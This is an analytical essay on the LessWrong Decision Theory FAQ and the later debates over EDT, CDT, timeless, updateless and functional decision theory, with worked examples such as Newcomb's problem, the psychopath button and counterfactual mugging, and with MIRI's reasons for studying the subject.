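Ellery Eells defended EDT in 1981 with the tickle defence. He supposed that the gene affects a person's choice by giving her a desire for gum, the "tickle", which she can notice before she decides. Suppose the desire makes her 90% sure that she has the gene. Chewing then gives her no further evidence about whether she has it. Her risk of death is 80.9% if she chews and 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11% = 90.2% if she doesn't, so EDT now favours chewing.

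Muehlhauser and crazy88 raise two objections to Eells's defence of EDT. Eells hoped to get the recommendations of CDT without relying on causation, but Howard Sobel argued in 1994 that the two theories would still disagree in some cases. The defence is also unwelcome to people who like EDT for favouring one-boxing. If the player already knows the beliefs and desires on which Omega based its prediction, her choice is no further evidence about box B, so EDT favours taking both boxes.

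The LessWrong Decision Theory FAQ concludes that EDT gives the wrong answer about gum if the tickle defence fails, and loses Newcomb's problem, as CDT does, if the defence succeeds. This conclusion is premature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Huttegger notes that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. The FAQ's Omega presumably does know more, since it has billions of sensors and a computer the size of the moon. An EDT agent who can feel her craving for gum but can't see everything Omega sees could chew the gum and also take only box B.

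Newcomb's soda, another of Yudkowsky's examples, is a harder case for EDT because the agent has no tickle to notice. Researchers randomly give each subject one of two sodas. The first causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second for vanilla. Subjects who drank the first soda receive $1 million, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. An EDT agent values chocolate at 900,000 and vanilla at 101,000, so she eats chocolate, although the soda she drank has already settled whether she gets the million.

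Those are the values EDT gives to one-boxing and two-boxing when Omega is 90% accurate. Muehlhauser and crazy88 present the soda as a case where EDT loses and Newcomb's problem as one where it wins. Anyone who agrees with both verdicts needs a theory that distinguishes the two cases by more than their conditional probabilities.

### The psychopath button

Andy Egan published the best-known case against CDT in 2007. In it, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, and quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

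Suppose pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he survives and −90 if he dies, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, but he would raise that to 95% if he learned he was going to press. A CDT agent uses the 5%, because pressing doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath. Pressing then scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so under CDT Paul should press. An EDT agent uses the 95%, which gives a score of −85, so under EDT he should not. Many people think EDT is right here.

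But Paul's 5% has to change as he makes up his mind. As he leans towards pressing, he gets evidence that he is a psychopath, and once the probability passes 10%, pressing scores below zero. If he then decides against it, he can again be confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks better. Schwarz calls this an unstable decision problem, because the more the agent is inclined towards either option, the more he should be inclined towards the other.

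Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce used this instability to defend CDT. They argued that a rational agent should take into account what he learns from his own deliberation, and that in some cases this leads him to a probability for each act instead of a firm choice. Suppose Paul would put his chance of being a psychopath at 1% if he learned that he wasn't going to press the button. He then settles at a just under 10% probability that he will press it, where the two acts have equal expected utility. Both accept that Paul may regret whatever he then does, but only Arntzenius thinks such regret counts against the rationality of the act.

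This shows that CDT need not tell Paul to press the button. It doesn't fully satisfy critics of CDT who side with Egan, because they think Paul clearly shouldn't press it, and at the balance point pressing is no worse than refraining. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, answers Egan differently, arguing that if cases like Newcomb's problem haven't already persuaded someone to give up CDT, Egan's cases give them no reason to do so.

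Muehlhauser and crazy88 also describe Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory. Like EDT, it uses conditional probabilities, but it values each outcome by how it compares with what the agent could otherwise have had. Agents who follow it chew the gum and don't press the button, but they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Winning decisions and winning agents

If one-boxers leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000, why aren't two-boxers rich? Joyce answered in 1999 with a dialogue between Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel says she isn't rich because Omega judged her the kind of person who takes the $1,000, so Box B was empty when she chose and $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel does, but she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

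Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish between a winning decision and a winning type of agent. One-boxers are the winning type because Omega rewards them, but two-boxing is the winning decision for anyone already facing the boxes. A CDT agent who hears about the game in advance can therefore have good reason to turn herself into a one-boxer before Omega makes its prediction, though doing so afterward would not help.

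They compare this with the gum case. People who don't chew gum live longer on average, so they could ask chewers, "if you're so smart, why aren't you healthy?" The chewers can fairly reply that non-chewers have luckier genes but are no more rational. Defenders of CDT likewise say that one-boxers are no more rational, and were just lucky to be the type that Omega rewards.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price don't accept this defence. They argue that if everyone knows in advance that one-boxing does better on average, then it is rational to one-box, and it is no use complaining that the game rewards irrationality. As it stands, their argument also seems to imply, wrongly, that people in the gum case shouldn't chew, because everyone there knows that people who don't chew do better on average. They need a reason to treat the cases differently, and the tickle defence could supply one. Among people with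 the same craving, those who chew do better, whereas one-boxers still do better among players who know the same things about themselves, as long as Omega knows more about them than they do.

A causal theorist can reply that these averages compare people with different amounts of money in front of them. Whether box B is full or empty, a player who takes both boxes leaves with more than a player who faces the same boxes and takes only B. Causal and evidential theorists already disagree about which comparison matters, so the argument about winning doesn't settle their dispute.

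In the comments on *Decision theory and “winning”*, the draft of this discussion, crazy88 noted that some newcomers think it obvious that academic defenders of CDT don't care about winning. crazy88 thought the defenders' actual argument deserved an answer and warned that attacking anything weaker would be a straw man. The FAQ takes no side. It suggests that readers who accept Joyce's defence should look for a theory that recommends taking both boxes, perhaps CDT or benchmark theory, and that those who don't should look for one that recommends taking a single box, such as timeless decision theory.

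The FAQ's claim that many decision theorists, perhaps most, support CDT fits the latest PhilPapers survey of philosophers (2020). PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave another answer. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) Decision theorists were much less divided, with 73% of the 48 favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one, according to the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

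### Perfect prediction and free choice

The longest argument about Newcomb's problem in the FAQ's comments began when a reader called incogn objected that it isn't a real problem in decision theory. In incogn's view, a perfect predictor and a player who is free to choose after the prediction could not both exist unless causes can work backwards in time, and the answer is easy once one of these assumptions is dropped. If the player is like a computer program that Omega can run in advance, the best program takes one box. If Omega's prediction has nothing to do with the player's choice, the player should take both. incogn therefore thought that one-boxers and two-boxers were answering different questions.

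Some readers replied with compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it. One argued that a decision is a process in the player's mind that turns her preferences into an act. The process still happens, and is still hers, even if someone else can work out the result beforehand. In the 2020 survey, 59% of the philosophers who answered the question on free will accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. incogn thought the terms too vague to be useful and maintained that CDT goes wrong only when someone gives it the wrong model of the situation.

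Another reader answered that, in CDT's model of the choice, the player's way of thinking causes both Omega's prediction and her decision, which is why the two match. To evaluate an act, a CDT agent imagines setting the decision directly. This cuts the decision's link to her way of thinking and leaves the prediction unchanged, so Pr(prediction | do(act)) = Pr(prediction). She may know that her choice and the prediction are perfectly correlated, but the calculation doesn't use that fact. incogn replied that CDT would recommend one-boxing if the decision were placed earlier, when the player's way of thinking is fixed. The other reader objected that this changes the problem, in which the player chooses which boxes to take, not what sort of player to be.

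In the comments on the draft, a reader raised a similar worry, asking why a CDT agent would consider the outcome of $1,001,000 when a perfect predictor makes it impossible. crazy88 answered that the agent doesn't need to consider it. She can be certain that Omega is perfect and that she is the type who takes both boxes, so she can be certain that box B is empty. Taking both boxes then gets her $1,000, while taking only box B gets her nothing. The reader agreed that this was consistent.

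incogn's objection also depends on Omega being perfect, which the FAQ doesn't require. As another commenter noted, the story only says that Omega has made a thousand correct predictions. incogn had suggested that an imperfect predictor is just a mixture of the two easy cases, but this assumes that the player should one-box whenever Omega has modelled her correctly, and causal theorists deny exactly that. Since a predictor who is right 51% of the time already sets EDT against CDT, the problem survives without any claim of perfect prediction.

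The objection exposes a real gap in the FAQ's description. Several readers asked what happens if the player tosses a coin to decide. If Omega can't predict the coin, it can't reliably predict the choices of players who use one. To close the gap, one reader suggested that Omega leave box B empty, or only partly fill it, for anyone who chooses at random.

Academic philosophers have since argued over a related difficulty for CDT in worlds where earlier events determine every choice. In the abstract of a 2013 paper on PhilArchive, Ahmed presents a case in which he thinks CDT violates its own guiding principles. He argues that its defenders can avoid this only by changing the theory so that it entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody can choose freely if earlier events determine what they do. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that Newcomb's problem supports CDT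 but thinks Ahmed's examples support EDT, and concludes that we need a new theory to get all the cases right.

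## Timeless decision theory and the FAQ's place in MIRI's reading list

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. Muehlhauser and crazy88 also describe three cases in which followers of either theory end up worse off than people who choose differently.

The first is Parfit's hitchhiker, which the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and he promises the only other driver nearby a large reward if she takes him home. He can pay only once he gets there, and by then he will have no reason to. He is also a hopeless liar, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him behind. Once he is home, paying can't cause his rescue or give him new evidence of it. A CDT or EDT agent would therefore keep the money, and so would be left in the desert too.

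In the transparent Newcomb problem, the player can see into both boxes. Omega put $1 million in box B only if it predicted that the player, on seeing the million, would take that box alone. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes, because they can already see what is inside. Omega foresees this and leaves box B empty, so they get only $1,000. An agent that would take only box B, even when it can see the $1,000 in the other box, gets the million.

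The third case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described on LessWrong in 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. Paying now gets her nothing, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

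Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge that refusing seems right. They argue for paying because rational agents often lose on a particular occasion, as when a sensible bet goes wrong, but shouldn't be the type of agent that loses overall. The comparison with a bet is weak, because a gambler commits her money before she knows the result, while this agent already knows it when Omega asks for the money. Paying in the mugging is also harder to accept than paying the driver or taking only one box. A hitchhiker who pays has been rescued, and a player who takes only the full box has a million dollars. Someone who pays Omega after tails gets nothing in return, so a person could reasonably pay the driver and still refuse Omega.

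### Choosing the output of a computation

The FAQ's last puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate rooms must each either confess to a bank robbery or lie about it. Each prisoner's sentence depends on what both do:

| | Partner confesses | Partner lies |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 10 years | 1 year |
| Lie | 25 years | 2 years |

A CDT agent confesses, because she can't influence her partner and confessing shortens her sentence whatever the partner does. An EDT agent may lie if she thinks her partner reasons as she does. Suppose she minds every year in prison equally and thinks her partner will make the same choice with probability *q*. She expects 25 − 23*q* years if she lies and 1 + 9*q* if she confesses, so she lies whenever *q* is above 0.75. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended a similar idea, which he called superrationality. He argued that people who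 know they reason alike should expect to reach the same conclusion, so they should choose the option that is best if everyone chooses it.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) also leads copies to cooperate, but it keeps most of CDT's machinery. It starts with a causal network, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. A CDT agent imagines setting her own decision and follows the arrows from there. A TDT agent does something slightly different:

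1. She adds a node to the network for the abstract computation that her decision carries out.
2. She draws arrows from that node to everything that depends on the computation's result, including other people's copies or models of it.
3. She imagines each possible output in turn, follows the arrows, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, the new node has arrows to the player's choice and to Omega's prediction, because Omega based its prediction on a model of her. If the output is "take one box", box B is full and she gets $1 million. If it is "take both", box B is empty and she gets $1,000. She therefore takes one box.

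The gene in the chewing gum case contains no model of the TDT agent's reasoning, so the new node has an arrow only to her own choice. She therefore chews the gum, as a CDT agent would. Unlike the tickle defence of EDT, this reasoning doesn't require her to notice a craving first.

In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, one node determines what both prisoners do. The only possible results are two years each or ten years each, so both lie and get two years.

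Muehlhauser and crazy88 do not state TDT formally, explaining that this would need a substantial document of its own, and refer readers to Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. The omission matters because TDT's results depend on where the agent draws the new arrows. Omega's model need not be an exact copy of the player, and the prisoners need only be "relevantly similar", but the FAQ gives no test for whether two processes count as the same computation. The FAQ also never applies TDT to the hitchhiker or the transparent boxes, although it uses both cases to show that CDT and EDT fall short.

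### Why one theory refuses the mugger and another pays

The FAQ applies TDT to counterfactual mugging and concludes that a TDT agent refuses to pay, even though Omega has modelled her just as it did in Newcomb's problem. It explains that she already knows the coin landed heads and so has nothing to gain, but in the FAQ's own description, Omega asks for money after tails. The explanation works if "heads" is changed to "tails". She treats her choice as settling what Omega predicted, but she also gives heads a probability of zero, so paying scores −$100 and refusing scores nothing.

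Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the FAQ doesn't cover, changes that last step. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, proposed it in 2009. The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes it as something like a guess at TDT, made because Yudkowsky was slow to publish the details. A UDT agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to each thing she might observe, and evaluates it using the probabilities she had before observing anything. Heads then has a probability of one half, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. When the coin lands tails, she follows the policy and pays the $100.

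The same method works in the other two cases. A policy of paying the driver gets the hitchhiker home, and a policy of taking only box B when it is full gets the player $1 million.

Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, reports that UDT and its relatives replaced TDT because TDT agents refuse to pay the mugger. In the discussion he records, the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant separates three questions about any decision theory:

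- Does the agent think of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm?
- Does she evaluate her options by their causal effects or by conditional probabilities?
- Does she use everything she has observed, or only her earlier probabilities?

TDT differs from CDT on the first question, and UDT differs from CDT on both the first and the third. The second question remains controversial even among people who favour UDT.

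### MIRI's research guide

In November 2014, MIRI published a guide for people who wanted to contribute to its research on the safety of advanced AI. Its author, the MIRI researcher Nate Soares, suggested either Peterson's textbook or the FAQ as an introduction to normative decision theory "in broad strokes". For a comparison of CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT, he sent readers instead to a paper by Hintze, who argues that UDT does better than the other three on a certain class of problems. Soares called UDT the most promising alternative, though not a solution. He recommended Wikipedia or the original book for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, although the FAQ explains it at length.

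The guide also explained why MIRI studied decision theory. Nobody knew how to specify an algorithm that would always take the best available action, even with unlimited computing power and a perfectly accurate model of the world. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and choose the action with the best result. But a deterministic program will output only one action, and it is unclear what "would happen" if it output another.

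The version of Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* now on MIRI's website illustrates the problem with a few lines of code. An agent can output One, Two or Three. It wrongly believes that Two leads to the best outcome, so it outputs Two and gets the middling outcome. Anyone reading the code can see that Three would have been better. But the program never outputs Three, so to ask what would happen if it did, we have to imagine a different program, and somebody has to specify which parts of the original would change.

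Soares thinks existing answers to this question are unsatisfactory because they lead agents to do badly in some cases where they could do well. He also thinks they could lead a self-modifying AI system to leave some of its flaws in place, because it would use the same faulty reasoning to judge whether to fix them.

MIRI kept the FAQ in the later version of the guide, recommending it as a quicker survey than Peterson's book, with a stronger focus on problems like Newcomb's. But MIRI added a note in March 2019 warning that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015 and directing people interested in its theoretical research to a newer introduction, *Embedded Agency*. The FAQ's inclusion is therefore only weak evidence that MIRI still considered it the best place to start.

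### Other introductions and the FAQ's readers

LessWrong also had other introductions to decision theory. A user called orthonormal wrote a series of posts on decision theories in 2012, and Soares wrote several more in 2014. In one, Soares uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that CDT overlooks connections between decisions when neither causes the other. In another, he argues that problems like Newcomb's are common because people routinely model how others will decide. The LessWrong wiki has entries on particular theories, and a 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory to academic philosophers. For someone who doesn't yet know what a decision matrix is, the FAQ is more useful than Soares's posts and the 2017 paper, which argue for a view.

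GreaterWrong lists 25 posts and comments that link to the FAQ, dating from March 2013 to March 2026. Eleven are from 2013, and none was posted between November 2020 and February 2026. The list includes MIRI's research guide, a MIRI fundraising post, posts about medical versions of Newcomb's problem, and a comment on the FAQ itself.

These links show that people on the forum used the FAQ as a reference, mostly in its early years. They don't show how many people followed a link, read past the part they needed, or understood it. The list also leaves out readers who came from a search engine or from MIRI's website.

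### The dispute over functional decision theory

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best result. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare an agent and a reliable predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on both, each shows 7336, though neither influences the other. A gene that causes disease isn't related to the agent's decision in this way, because the gene doesn't compute what she will do.

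To show that this difference matters, they imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. Before Omega makes its prediction, she would gladly commit to taking one box. But if a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, she would see no point in committing not to smoke, because this wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. The argument shows that the two cases differ before the prediction, but not that they still differ once the agent faces the boxes.

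In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he found the theory unconvincing when he refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. In his main example, a blackmailer will ruin someone unless she pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim knows she will never face such a threat again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", because she has already been blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid the threat.

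The LessWrong commenter dxu replied that the victim can't assume she is real, because she might be a hypothetical version of herself whose behaviour determines whether the blackmailer makes the threat. If she refuses, she is probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

This reply seems more plausible if the predictor simulates people in detail. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that near-perfect prediction would require such simulations. On a functionalist view, which holds that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, a simulated player would be conscious and couldn't tell that she was simulated. Neal thinks CDT then recommends taking one box, because the player's choice might determine what goes into box B. He thinks the player should take both boxes if the predictor is less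 accurate and relies on statistical patterns. A blackmailer who judges people by their reputations doesn't simulate them either, so dxu's reply does little to defend refusing him.

Another reader argued that FDT agents still do better overall because they rarely face blackmail. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he prefers to compare how agents do in a given problem, however it arose. Defenders of CDT likewise distinguish winning decisions from winning types of agent.

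Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents don't do better even on average. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he values his own existence and believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. An FDT agent therefore has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent stays childless and has a much better life.

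His technical objection concerns the supposition that the agent's decision function has a different output. If the function outputs "one box", it is mathematically false that it outputs "two boxes", and in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to assign probabilities under such a supposition, and acknowledge that this is an open problem. The gap is serious because without those probabilities there is no general way to calculate what FDT recommends.

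One way around this is to use conditional probabilities instead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that, much like EDT agents, treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. This captures some of the ideas behind FDT without impossible suppositions.

The LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, that people could commit now to doing whatever it would have been best to commit to in advance, without claiming that each resulting act is rational when the time comes. A CDT agent can accept much of this.

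But keeping the commitment can be disastrous, as the post shows with a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right box will cover her home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. Omega put a bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right box on seeing a bomb there. Omega is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She can see a bomb in the left box. If she was willing to accept that tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning, her best policy beforehand was to take the left box, so the commitment now requires her to take it and burn to death.

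### Updateless decision theory today

Dai, who invented UDT, now doubts that it is on the right track. His *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists problems that he believes nobody has definitively solved. One arises when a few CDT agents live among many UDT agents and nobody can tell them apart. Suppose nine in ten agents follow UDT, and the agents play the FAQ's prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. The UDT agents lie and serve 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 25 = 4.3 years on average, while the CDT agents confess and serve only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years. The UDT agents can't do better by confessing too, because everyone would then serve ten years, and the CDT agents have no reason to switch to UDT.

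Dai also points out that UDT assumes an agent can read her own source code and work out how her decisions relate to those of others. Humans can't do this, so it is unclear how they should apply the theory. One researcher replied that later mathematical work supports the intuition behind UDT, even if the early attempts to formalize it were wrong, but Dai remained sceptical.

Another difficulty is that a UDT agent keeps judging policies by her original probabilities, however much she observes. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, notes that in some senses such an agent "does not learn". This does little harm in a puzzle with a known coin, but it could be disastrous if her original beliefs were badly wrong. Proposals from 2023 to 2025 would let some of those probabilities change without making her update fully on everything she sees.

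Researchers are also studying whether agents that follow UDT would keep their important properties as they change over time. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some basic results for several versions of UDT.
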